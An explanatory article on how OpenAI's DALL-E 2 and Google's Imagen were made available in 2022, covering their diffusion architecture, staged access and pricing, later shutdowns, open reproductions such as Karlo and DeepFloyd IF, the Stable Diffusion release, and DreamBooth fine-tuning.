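# What "released" means for closed AI models: DALL-E 2 and Imagen in 2022

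## How do these models work, and what parts can be shared?

DALL-E 2 and Imagen are text-to-image models, computer systems that draw a new picture to match a written description. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Google announced Imagen on 23 May. The two systems used closely related methods, and each was presented with a research paper and a gallery of striking pictures. Nobody outside Google could use Imagen, but OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 as a limited preview, meaning access for people the developer has chosen. The first group consisted of 200 artists, researchers and "trusted users" (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that the company began adding up to 1,000 more people each week in mid-May.

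DALL-E 2 and Imagen are both closed models. The companies that made them kept the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Calling either model "released" therefore requires saying what the company made available, and it helps to know first what the systems consist of.

### From noise to a picture

DALL-E 2 and Imagen are diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this method could produce high-quality pictures. Its models generated faces, bedrooms and churches without using text.

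Training works by spoiling good pictures and having a neural network estimate the damage. The program takes a training picture $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise the same size as the picture, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With the settings that Ho and colleagues chose, the original picture has about 0.6% of its strength left by step 1,000, so only noise is visible. The network receives the noisy picture $x_t$ and the step number $t$, and outputs an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, and repeats this with new pictures and noise.

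Generation runs the other way, starting from pure static. The network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts a small part of that prediction, adds a little new randomness, and feeds the result back into the network. Ho and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times. The small steps matter because removing all the predicted noise at once from near-pure static would leave only a blurry average of the possible pictures. Different starting static leads to a different picture, so one description can yield any number of images.

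To steer this with text, the developer converts the caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands in for its meaning, and supplies it to the network as an extra input. That alone steers rather weakly. Both systems strengthen it with a trick, classifier-free guidance, which Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the Imagen paper, describe as critical to their results. During training they blanked out the caption 10% of the time, so that one network learned to guess the noise both with a caption $c$ and without. At each step of generation the program combines the two guesses:

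$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

With the guidance weight $w$ at 1, the program uses only the captioned guess. With $w$ at 8, it takes eight times the captioned guess minus seven times the uncaptioned one, which exaggerates the difference the caption makes. High weights also make the colors garish. Saharia and colleagues found that these weights pushed pixel values outside the range of the training pictures, and they added a correction that pulls the values back at every step.

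### One prompt through two systems

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page showed pictures for a version of the prompt "an astronaut riding a horse", and the Imagen team used nearly the same prompt when testing their color correction.

DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that converts both pictures and captions into embeddings, in such a way that a picture and its own caption end up close together. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, set out the steps:

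1. CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into a text embedding.
2. A "prior" uses the caption and its embedding to predict an image embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP might assign to a picture of an astronaut on a horse. There is still no picture. The prior is itself a diffusion model, but it removes noise from an embedding instead of from pixels. It produces two candidates and the program keeps whichever lies closer to the text embedding.
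3. A decoder draws a picture of 64×64 pixels from the image embedding, in 250 steps.
4. Two upsamplers, also diffusion models, enlarge it to 256×256 and then to 1024×1024. Neither of them uses the caption.

If $y$ is the caption, $z$ the image embedding and $x$ the picture, then $P(x|y) = P(x|z,y)\,P(z|y)$. The prior supplies $P(z|y)$ and the decoder supplies $P(x|z,y)$. The measured benefit of producing an image embedding first was modest. Ramesh and colleagues compared a small version of the system that had a prior with one whose decoder worked directly from CLIP's text embedding. Human raters preferred the version with the prior 57% of the time for realism and 53% of the time for matching the caption. The decoder can also start from the embedding of an existing picture and draw variations on it.

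Imagen has no prior. It passes the caption to T5-XXL, an off-the-shelf language model trained only on text. The Imagen team kept that model frozen, leaving its weights unchanged while training everything else. T5-XXL produces a sequence of embeddings for the caption rather than a single summary. A diffusion model uses that sequence to draw the astronaut at 64×64, and two more enlarge the result to 256×256 and then 1024×1024, both also using the caption. Saharia and colleagues considered this much simpler than DALL-E 2, and *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, also describes it as the simpler architecture. Saharia and colleagues also found that a larger text encoder improved the pictures more than a larger drawing model did.

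The choice of text encoder affects which mistakes a model makes. Ramesh and colleagues reported that their system struggled to draw a red cube on top of a blue cube, often mixing up the cubes' colors. They suspected that a CLIP embedding does not tie properties to objects. Imagen did better with colors, but both systems struggled when Saharia and colleagues gave them prompts with conflicting content, such as a horse riding an astronaut.

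The two teams reported these sizes, where a parameter is one learned number:

| Stage | DALL-E 2 | Imagen |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the caption | CLIP text encoder, 24 layers | T5-XXL encoder, 4.6 billion parameters |
| Predicting an image embedding | Prior, 1 billion | None |
| Drawing at 64×64 | 3.5 billion | 2 billion |
| Enlarging to 256×256 | 700 million | 600 million |
| Enlarging to 1024×1024 | 300 million | 400 million |
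| Captioned training pictures | About 650 million for CLIP, of which about 250 million for the other stages | About 460 million from Google's internal datasets and 400 million from LAION, a public dataset |

Imagen's stages have 7.6 billion parameters in total. At two bytes per parameter, the files take up about 15 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

### What a developer can hand over

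A developer can share some pieces of such a system and keep others:

- The paper. Both companies published one, detailed enough to include layer sizes and learning rates. The Imagen appendix also has fragments of pseudo-code.
- The code, meaning the programs that train the model and run it. Ho and colleagues had posted theirs in 2020. OpenAI did not do so for DALL-E 2, and Google Research's *Imagen* page announced a decision "not to release code or a public demo".
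- The training data. OpenAI kept its collection of captioned pictures, and Google kept its internal datasets. The LAION portion of Imagen's data was already public.
- The weights. Neither company shared them.
- Sample outputs. Both companies published plenty. Google's page also let visitors assemble a prompt by clicking on words: a panda or a raccoon, on a bike or with a guitar, in a garden or on a beach. The menu allowed 360 combinations, whose pictures Google had almost certainly made in advance, and there was no box to type in.
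- A hosted service, which runs the model on the developer's own computers and sends back the results. OpenAI offered one to the people it had selected.
- Risk documents. OpenAI published a separate account of the preview's risks and limitations, an early example of what the industry now calls a system card. Google put its discussion of risks in the paper and, in shorter form, on the web page.

To make a new picture, such as a walrus in a phone booth, someone needs either a hosted service that will accept the request, or the weights for every stage from the text encoder to the last upsampler, along with code to run them and a computer with enough memory. Nothing else on the list is enough. Code without weights produces only static because the network is filled with random numbers, and sample outputs show only what other people asked for.

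The paper and the data would let a team with enough money train its own system. For Imagen's 64×64 model alone, Google used 256 of its specialized TPU chips and 2.5 million training steps with 2,048 examples in each, or about 5 billion examples counting repeats. The team's model would still have different weights and produce different pictures. Replacing missing code is easier, because a good programmer with the weights and a detailed paper has a fair chance of rewriting it. This difference is why so much of the argument about openness is about the weights.

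People without access could also ask someone who had it to enter requests for them. In The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022), the OpenAI researcher Alex Nichol entered requests while a reporter watched the system produce new pictures. OpenAI was not yet sharing the system with the general public.

### The model and the service around it

People in OpenAI's preview used DALL-E 2 through accounts on a website and never had a copy of the model. OpenAI described filters that blocked text prompts and uploaded images if they might break its content policy, backed by automated and human monitoring. NPR (2022), which tried the preview, reported that testers could make 50 images a day, a cap meant to ease the load on the company's servers. These controls are not part of the model's weights, so OpenAI could quickly tighten a filter or raise the limit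 without retraining the model.

Other safeguards are built into the model itself. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. This step removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures were harmless. The company also removed near-duplicates, after finding that earlier versions of the model sometimes reproduced pictures that appeared many times in the training data. These changes shape the weights, so anyone who obtained a copy of the weights would also get their effects, but not the prompt filters, which run on OpenAI's computers.

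The service ran a different model from the one described in the paper. Ramesh and colleagues noted in an appendix that OpenAI had trained a separate "production version" of similar size, with a modified design, longer training and a larger dataset filtered for safety and visual appeal. The showcase pictures at the front of their paper came from the production version, while the parameter counts and training details are for the research version. An outsider who rebuilt the system exactly as the paper described would still not have had the model that preview users had access to.

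The service also changed over time. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* introduced a technique to make pictures of people more diverse, which took effect "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" left out race and gender. OpenAI did not specify the mechanism. Researchers who experimented with the service thought it was quietly adding words such as "black" and "female" to users' prompts, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of problems with AI systems. If they were right, the same prompt could produce different people in June and August without any change to the model's weights.

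OpenAI has kept this layered arrangement while replacing the models. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* listed improvements to the model separately from the checks in the surrounding system. In March 2025 the company introduced image generation built into GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that also handles text, and reported that the feature used the existing safety infrastructure (OpenAI, 2025). By 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* documentation described checks on the request, any uploaded images and the finished picture, so the system can now generate an image and then withhold it from the person who requested it.

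## What could the public use in 2022, and when?

In April 2022 OpenAI let about 200 chosen people use DALL-E 2. Just under seven months later it opened an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Google announced Imagen in May, and by the end of the year it had promised the public only two small demos, one for drawing cities and the other for drawing monsters.

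### DALL-E 2, from 200 people to 3 million

OpenAI widened access in steps:

| Date in 2022 | OpenAI's name for the stage | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Use that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Research preview | About 200 artists, researchers and "trusted users" | None |
| 18 May | Research preview | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waitlist | 3 million images since April |
| 20 July | Beta | A million more people from the waitlist, over several weeks | None |
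| 28 September | Beta without a waitlist | Anyone who signed up | 1.5 million users, 2 million images a day |
| 3 November | API in public beta | Any customer of OpenAI's API | 3 million users, 4 million images a day |

The research preview was free, but users did not yet have the right to sell the pictures they made. OpenAI asked them not to share realistic pictures that included faces, and it closed the accounts of people who broke its content policy. People without access could join the waitlist and, as OpenAI suggested in May, look at pictures on the company's Instagram account in the meantime.

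The figure of 200 people probably describes only the first days. NPR reported a limit of 50 images a day, so 200 people could have made up to a little over 400,000 images between early April and 18 May, but OpenAI counted 3 million. Either the group had grown by then, or the limit was looser than NPR understood, perhaps because it applied to requests and each request returned several images.

In May OpenAI hoped to admit people to DALL·E 2 faster as it gained confidence in its safety system. At 1,000 people a week, admitting a million would have taken about 19 years. In *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), OpenAI promised a million invitations "over the coming weeks".

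The beta also introduced a price. One credit paid for one request, which returned four pictures for a new prompt, or three for an edit or variation of an existing picture. Each user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 each month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. That works out to about 13 cents a request, or a little over 3 cents a picture for a new prompt.

The beta may have reduced the number of free images for people who were already in the preview. At 50 free images a day, they could make about 1,500 in a month. In the beta, 15 free credits came to 60 images, and anyone who wanted 1,500 would have had to buy four packs of credits, for $60 in total. OpenAI invited artists who could not afford this to apply for subsidized access. It later limited free credits to people who had signed up before 6 April 2023.

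In July, OpenAI gave users "full usage rights to commercialize" their images, including the right to reprint them and put them on merchandise. These rights also covered images made during the preview. Some users had already told the company about plans for children's books, game characters and film storyboards. OpenAI still did not allow violent, adult or political images, and it still rejected uploads with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures.

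In August OpenAI added outpainting, a tool that extends a picture beyond its original edges. That same month Stability AI put the weights of a competing model, Stable Diffusion, online for anyone to download.

OpenAI ended the waitlist on 28 September (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022), so members of the public could sign up and start making pictures immediately. Many software companies would call this general availability, the stage at which any customer may use a product, but OpenAI kept the word "beta". The reported 1.5 million users made two million images a day, or about 40 each per month, which suggests fairly light use. At that rate, the average user could stay within the free allowance. Both figures had doubled in November, so the ratio was the same.

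OpenAI was testing the API with several customers by September and opened it in public beta on 3 November. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) lists some early customers. Microsoft was building DALL-E 2 into Designer, a new graphic design app, and into its Bing search engine and Edge browser. CALA, a fashion platform, used it to generate clothing designs from descriptions or reference images, and the photo company Mixtiles used it to make pictures for people's walls. Customers of these businesses could use DALL-E 2 without dealing with OpenAI, but OpenAI's filters still applied, because the API had built-in checks for things like gore and hate symbols.

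API customers paid per picture. In spring 2025, a commenter in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Labs.openai website down despite may 1st deadline* compared the API price of 2 cents for the largest size with 13 cents on the website. But the 13 cents bought a credit that returned four pictures, so the difference per picture was smaller.

### OpenAI's conflicting dates

Anyone who looks up this history on OpenAI's website can easily get it wrong. The September announcement ends with a timeline of the project, and the version now online puts most of the steps a month too early. In an archived copy of the same announcement, OpenAI (2022) had later months for them:

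| Step | Timeline on OpenAI's site now | Archived copy | OpenAI's dated posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview for 200 people | March 2022 | April 2022 | "Last month", in the post of 18 May |
| Up to 1,000 new users a week | April | May | 18 May |
| Paid beta | June | July | 20 July |
| Outpainting | July | August | No post compared here |
| End of the waitlist | September | September | September |

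The dated posts are more reliable, because OpenAI wrote them as the events happened. On 18 May it said the weekly admissions were just beginning, and on 20 July it said beta invitations were starting "today". The archived timeline matches both.

The error also affects older entries. The archived copy dates the announcement of the first DALL-E to January 2021, but the current page dates it to December 2020. Software probably caused such a regular error. The website may store "April 2022" as midnight on 1 April and then display it in a time zone a few hours behind, where the date is still 31 March, so the page shows "March 2022". This is a guess, and it does not explain why the September entry did not change. A writer who relied on the current page would date the preview to March, before OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2.

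### Imagen, from a menu to a product

Google described Imagen as research, and in May 2022 it released a paper and a web page to the public. The closest thing to a demo was a menu of prompt words, which Google Research put under the line "Click on a word below and Imagen!" Visitors who clicked almost certainly saw pictures that had already been generated, although the line sounds like an invitation to run the model.

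In June Google announced a second text-to-image model, Parti, which Google Research calls Imagen's "sibling model". Parti builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, instead of removing noise. The public could read about Parti and look at samples but could not use it.

The first promise of access came on 2 November. Google announced two demos for AI Test Kitchen, an invitation-only phone app for trying out its experimental AI. According to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos*, the app had opened in August with three demos of LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, and was available in English in six countries: Australia, Canada, Kenya, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The new demos were "coming soon" as part of what Google called "Season 2":

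- City Dreamer drew an imaginary city from the user's description.
- Wobble drew a monster, which the user could then animate and make dance.

Each demo was meant only for images within its theme. Gizmodo's *Google Will Let You Experiment With Its AI Image Generator…But Barely* described them as "extremely limited use cases" through which Google hoped to collect feedback without causing much harm. At the same event, Google showed sample clips from two text-to-video systems, Imagen Video and Phenaki, but offered no demo of either. OpenAI opened its API the next day, so developers could build businesses on DALL-E 2 in November 2022, while people with an invitation from Google were waiting to use the monster demo.

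Businesses got a fuller version of Imagen on 10 May 2023, almost a year after the paper. Google added it to Vertex AI, the part of its cloud service where companies build software on AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud launches new generative AI features for Vertex AI* (2023) described customers typing their own prompts, such as a "studio photo of a teal colored bucket bag", then giving further instructions to change the color or add a tassel. They could also upload a photo of a real handbag and place it in a new scene. Vertex AI's catalogue of models was in public preview, but Google at first restricted Imagen to customers it had approved.

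Imagen also reached people through other products in 2023. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* lists an experimental version of Google Search and the AI features in Slides and Meet, and names Canva and Snap among the businesses that used the API.

With that post, from early 2024, Google opened its image generator to a wide public. It made Imagen 2 available in Bard, its chatbot at the time, to users in most countries who wrote in English. It also introduced ImageFX, a web tool with little more than a prompt box and some suggested changes. Google wrote that it was making Imagen 2 "more widely available" and used the word "releasing" only for ImageFX, which it called an experiment.

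More than a year and a half after the Imagen paper, the public got a newer model, Imagen 2. Google had trained it on pictures with better descriptions and reported that it drew more realistic hands and faces. Google also put an invisible watermark in the pictures from its consumer products and used filters to avoid pictures of named people. Because Bard used Imagen 2 in 2024, its pictures can't be used to judge the Imagen of May 2022.

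### What people can still use in December 2026

OpenAI has shut down DALL-E 2, and Google scheduled the last Imagen models to close in August 2026.

DALL-E 2 closed over two years, beginning with its website. In April 2024 OpenAI stopped selling credits and taking new customers there, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI Will Close its First AI Image Generator DALL-E 2* (2024) reported. People with unused credits could spend them until 1 May 2025 or for a year after purchase. OpenAI already had a far more capable successor, DALL-E 3, but some people preferred the old model. Pau Garcia, who worked on a project recreating people's memories as pictures, had chosen DALL-E 2 because its images were blurry and dreamlike. About a week before the news, Garcia told PetaPixel of being "really scared" that OpenAI would close it.

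The website stopped loading for some users shortly before the deadline in 2025. One of them wrote in *Labs.openai website down despite may 1st deadline* that they had unsaved work on it, and a reply in the thread promised a fix. Another commenter pointed out that DALL-E 2 was still available through the API, though they doubted that its quality was the same. The API required some programming and did not include tools such as the editing canvas. People who could not write code or find an app that used the model effectively lost access to DALL-E 2 when the website ended.

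The API remained available for another year. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company notified developers on 14 November 2025 and removed both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026. Outside developers had been able to build on DALL-E 2 for three and a half years. The DALL-E name remained a little longer in ChatGPT, on a ready-made version of the chatbot for generating images. Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) called this the last visible trace of DALL-E there and relayed OpenAI's advice to download any pictures before its removal.

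OpenAI suggested three replacements for DALL-E 2, and they are disappearing too:

- gpt-image-1 was due to shut down on 23 October 2026.
- gpt-image-1-mini was due to follow on 1 December.
- gpt-image-2 has until 10 February 2027, nine months after the end of DALL-E 2 in the API.

Notice periods have also become shorter. Developers had almost exactly six months to move away from DALL-E 2. By November 2026, OpenAI promised at least three months' notice for image models, and it gave gpt-image-2 users exactly three months.

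Google's shutdown date for Imagen is less clear because it changed. The release notes for Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI* for 24 March 2026 listed 14 Imagen services for retirement, from one of the earliest, "imagegeneration@002", to three versions of Imagen 4. Google Cloud advised customers to switch before 30 June. *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*, a guide from Google's app development toolkit Firebase, at first gave 24 June as the shutdown date for all Imagen models. A later version changed this to "as early as August 17, 2026" for every Google service that offered the models.

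On 15 June Google also set 17 August as the shutdown date for Imagen 4 in its main API for developers. The API's changelog, which continues into October 2026, lists no further postponement. It has no entry confirming the shutdown either, though it has such entries for some other models. Imagen most likely ended on 17 August or soon after.

Google had already moved its own image tools to other models. In February 2026, it announced in *New ways to create and refine content in Flow* that it was moving the best features of ImageFX into Flow, a tool for making pictures and videos with Nano Banana, Google's newer family of image models. Developers who had built on Imagen had to change their code. Firebase explains that Nano Banana returns one picture per request, so an app that used to request several at once now has to send a separate request for each.

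In December 2026 OpenAI offers image generation in ChatGPT, including on free accounts, and recommends two models to developers, gpt-image-2.6-sunburst and gpt-image-2.6-flare. Google offers several versions of Nano Banana, the newest from October. The papers on DALL-E 2 and Imagen, the sample pictures, and whatever users saved are still available. But neither company ever shared the weights, so nobody outside each company can make new pictures with its 2022 model.

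## What does each kind of access let an outsider do?

What outsiders can do with a model, and for how long, depends mostly on which parts of it they can copy to their own computers. When OpenAI removed DALL-E 2 from its API in May 2026, businesses that still relied on it had to switch to another model. People who downloaded Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and kept the files can still run it, whatever its developers have decided since.

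Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options in six levels, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, though the public may know it exists. Imagen is one of Solaiman's examples.
- Staged: the developer opens the system in steps, with time between them to study the risks. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model, which it published in four sizes over nine months.
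- Hosted: people use the model on the developer's website or app. Solaiman's examples include DALL-E 2.
- API: other software can use the model too. Solaiman notes that DALL-E 2 later moved to this level.
- Downloadable: anyone, or anyone the developer approves, can get the weights, but the developer keeps back something else, such as the training data.
- Fully open: the weights, code, data and documentation are all public. The language models GPT-J and BLOOM are examples.

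Imagen only partly fits the label "fully closed". Solaiman defines a fully closed system as one whose components are all inaccessible to outsiders, but also counts a technical paper about training as a component that helps people replicate a model. Google published such a paper. Outsiders could not access Imagen itself, but those able to build a similar model could use the paper to help them do so.

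OpenAI let people use DALL-E 2 in steps, but this only partly fits Solaiman's definition of staged access, in which the developer sets the period in advance. OpenAI tied the pace to its confidence in its safety system. Solaiman separately calls access "gated" if the developer selects the users, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2's website until it ended the waitlist in September 2022. Both models were typical of their makers. In Solaiman's survey, Google and its sister company DeepMind had the most closed systems, while OpenAI was the company that most often restricted access without closing it completely.

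The table combines Solaiman's descriptions with what people could do with DALL-E 2. It has no column for staged access because what an outsider can do with a staged system depends on its current stage.

| Can an outsider... | Fully closed | Hosted | API | Downloadable | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make new images? | No | Yes, within the filters | Yes, within the filters | Yes | Yes |
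| run thousands of tests? | No | Slowly, by hand | Yes, for a fee and within speed limits | Yes, with the hardware | Yes, with the hardware |
| fix the version? | No | No | Only if the developer offers fixed versions, and until it retires them | Yes | Yes |
| inspect the internals? | No | No | Very little | Yes | Yes, and the training data |
| fine-tune the model? | No | Rarely | Only if the developer offers it | Yes | Yes |
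| remove the filters? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| rebuild the model from scratch? | Only a lookalike, from the paper | Only a lookalike | Only a lookalike | Only a lookalike, without the data and training code | Yes, with enough computing power |
| keep using it if the developer changes its mind? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Moving from a website to an API matters most for testing. Suppose a researcher wants 10,000 pictures to measure how often the word "nurse" produces a man. At the preview's limit of 50 images a day, reported by NPR, this would have taken 200 days. Through the API, a short program could have requested them all for $200, at 2 cents a picture. However, Solaiman notes that OpenAI limited how fast API customers could send requests.

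Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues warn in *Beyond Release* (2025) that the model behind a website or an API can change without notice. A researcher who repeats a test and gets different pictures may not know whether the developer changed the weights, a filter or the way it handles prompts. In July 2022, for example, OpenAI changed how it handled prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. Version names such as Google's "imagegeneration@002" help researchers repeat tests on the same model, but only until the company retires that version.

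Users can't remove the filters on a hosted service, but they can delete a filter from the code of a model they have downloaded. Safeguards in the weights themselves take only a little more work to remove. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, explain that fine-tuning can undo them cheaply, and that people sometimes weaken them by accident while training a model for something harmless. Solaiman and colleagues point out that customers can also override a closed model's safeguards if the developer lets them fine-tune it.

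Özcan and colleagues also stress that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. They mean this as a warning, but users can see it as an advantage. Pau Garcia, who was afraid of losing DALL-E 2's blurry, dreamlike style, would have had little reason to worry if he could have saved the model's weights on his own hard drive.

### Rebuilding a model from its paper

Phil Wang, a programmer who publishes code as lucidrains, created a public repository for his work on DALL-E 2's design on 7 April 2022, the day after OpenAI announced the model. He created one for Imagen on 23 May, the day Google announced it.

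Wang shared code without a trained model, so anyone who wanted pictures had to supply the data and the computing power. In *imagen-pytorch*, lucidrains (2022) put random numbers where the training pictures should go, with the comment "mock images (get a lot of this)", and then told users to repeat the training step "many many many many" times.

Outsiders did not have to supply everything themselves, because both designs used some parts that were already public. OpenAI had published several versions of CLIP, the model that DALL-E 2 uses to relate captions to pictures. In *DALLE2-pytorch*, lucidrains (2022) suggested using one of these, while noting that OpenAI might have a more powerful unpublished version. Google had published the weights of T5-XXL, Imagen's text encoder, before it built Imagen. The Imagen team left T5-XXL unchanged, and it has 4.6 billion of Imagen's 7.6 billion parameters,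 so about 60% of the parameters in this "fully closed" model were already available to download, though the parts that generate the image were not.

The first results were modest. Wang's version of the DALL-E 2 decoder learned to draw flowers, without captions. Other people trained working versions of the prior, the stage that predicts an image embedding from a caption. Wang thought these trials confirmed OpenAI's finding that a prior makes the pictures more varied. One volunteer ran the training programs on 800 graphics processors without problems.

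LAION, the nonprofit whose public dataset Google had used for part of Imagen's training, then began training the parts of DALL-E 2 on a larger scale. Stability AI, the company that put Stable Diffusion online, provided the computing power. LAION's *DALLE2-PyTorch* collection has downloadable weights for a prior, a decoder and an upsampler, under a license that allows almost any use. On its page for the prior, LAION cautioned that the model was a recreation of one part of OpenAI's paper, not the DALL-E 2 that people might have seen on the web.

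Two companies went on to train complete systems and share their weights. Before the end of 2022 Kakao Brain, the AI laboratory of the South Korean internet company Kakao, published Karlo, which follows the design of DALL-E 2. In April 2023 Stability AI and its research lab DeepFloyd published DeepFloyd IF, which follows Imagen. The figures for the copies come from Kakao Brain's *Karlo-v1.0.alpha on COYO-100M and CC15M* and from Stability AI:

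| | DALL-E 2 | Karlo | Imagen | DeepFloyd IF, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned training pictures | About 250 million, plus others for CLIP | 115 million | About 860 million | 1 billion |
| Text encoder | CLIP | OpenAI's public CLIP | T5-XXL | T5-XXL |
| Prior | 1 billion parameters | 1 billion | None | None |
| Drawing at 64×64 | 3.5 billion | 900 million | 2 billion | 4.3 billion |
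| Enlarging to 256×256 | 700 million | Two parts of 700 million | 600 million | 1.2 billion |
| Enlarging to 1024×1024 | 300 million | None | 400 million | 700 million, withheld at launch |
| FID on COCO photographs (lower is better) | 10.4 | 14.4 | 7.27 | 6.66 |

FID measures how much a large batch of generated pictures differs statistically from real photographs. Karlo scored clearly worse than DALL-E 2, which isn't surprising, since Kakao Brain trained it on fewer than half as many pictures and used a drawing model about a quarter of the size. Karlo also generated smaller pictures. DeepFloyd IF scored slightly better than Imagen, but its drawing model was more than twice as large.

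These scores are only a rough measure of how close the copies came. They depend on settings that each team chooses, such as the guidance weight, and FID doesn't check whether a particular picture matches its caption. Stability AI advertised clear lettering as one of DeepFloyd IF's strengths, but when the programmer and AI blogger Simon Willison asked the model for a raccoon holding a sign that said "I will eat your trash", he found that it "didn't quite get the text right" (*IF by DeepFloyd Lab*, 2023).

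The computing needs were large, but within reach of a well-funded startup. A copy of DeepFloyd's documentation in the PaddleNLP software library lists 160 Nvidia A100 processors for training the mid-size version of the 64×64 model. The training ran for 2.5 million steps, the same number Google used for Imagen's 64×64 model, and then for another 500,000.

DeepFloyd IF, a downloadable model with a score similar to Imagen's, came out about eleven months after the Imagen paper. It was not fully open. According to the European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers share, DeepFloyd published no training code and required people to accept a license before downloading the weights. Stability AI allowed only non-commercial research at first. It also held back the last enlarging stage, although users could use Stable Diffusion's upscaler instead.

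Outsiders can't use Karlo or DeepFloyd IF to find out what OpenAI's or Google's model would have generated. For example, they would learn very little about whether Imagen generated mostly male surgeons by counting the male surgeons in DeepFloyd IF's images.

### How Stable Diffusion came out

Stable Diffusion reached the public differently because its developers planned from the start to share the weights. Patrick Esser of the software company Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich led the project with Stability AI's support. The release took about two weeks in August 2022 and did not go as planned.

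Sources differ on how Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion. Solaiman writes that the company began with a hosted test, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a "first stage" in which researchers could apply for the weights, with a public release to follow soon. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), a news report of 18 August, put the number of researchers at just over a thousand. The hosted test and the release to researchers probably happened at about the same time. The researchers' copies would explain the leak, since people who use a model through a website have no file to pass on.

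The researchers had received the weights under an earlier license, which appears in Rombach and Esser (2022), *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*. It limited the weights to research and barred recipients from distributing them "directly or indirectly without explicit consent". At least one person evidently ignored this. Solaiman regards selecting users as an unreliable safeguard for downloadable models, because researchers share things within their circles without the developer seeing it. Selection still adds some barriers to access.

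On 22 August Stability AI opened the download to everyone. ETCentric had reported four days earlier that the company expected to do this "in the coming weeks", so the leak may have sped up the release. Rombach and Esser replaced the research-only terms with the CreativeML Open RAIL-M license, dated the same day. According to Willison (2022), people could now try the model on the DreamStudio website, which was free at the time, or run it on their own computer if they had a good enough graphics card. They could also use it commercially. The license prohibited certain uses, including breaking the law, generating false information and discriminating against people.

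Prohibiting a use is much easier than preventing it. OpenAI could see people's DALL-E 2 prompts and close their accounts, but Stability AI couldn't see what people did with Stable Diffusion on their own computers. ETCentric noted that Stable Diffusion lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures. It had a safety filter, but Solaiman cites research showing that this mainly blocked sexual images, not violence or gore. In a later example from Özcan and colleagues, people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's license explicitly prohibited this.

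### What people did with the weights

DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method from August 2022, requires access to a model's weights. A text-to-image model can't draw a particular dog from a prompt alone, because no description is detailed enough to single out one animal. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) used DreamBooth to teach models to draw a particular subject from three to five photographs. Most of the team worked at Google Research, so they could use Imagen.

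They name the dog with a rare string of letters that means almost nothing to the model, written here as [V], and label every photograph "a [V] dog". Then they continue training the model on those few pictures. The word "dog" lets the model draw on what it has already learned about how dogs look and move, while [V] comes to stand for the features of this particular dog. Afterwards a user can ask for "a [V] dog in the Acropolis".

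Training on so few pictures can damage the model. It may forget what other dogs look like, so that every "dog" starts to resemble the one in the photographs, or it may keep repeating the same poses. To prevent this, Ruiz and colleagues first have the original model draw about 1,000 ordinary dogs, and then mix these into the training. Leaving out a factor that depends on the amount of noise, each training step reduces

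$$\|\hat{x}_\theta(x_t, c) - x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat{x}_\theta(x'_{t'}, c') - x'\|^2$$

Here $x$ is a photograph of the particular dog, $x_t$ is the same photograph with noise added, and $c$ is the embedding of "a [V] dog". The network's estimate of the clean picture is $\hat{x}_\theta$. The second half repeats this with $x'$, a picture of a dog that the original model generated, and the caption "a dog". The weight of the second half is $\lambda$, and Ruiz and colleagues found that 1 worked well. About 1,000 training steps were enough, which took five minutes on a single processor.

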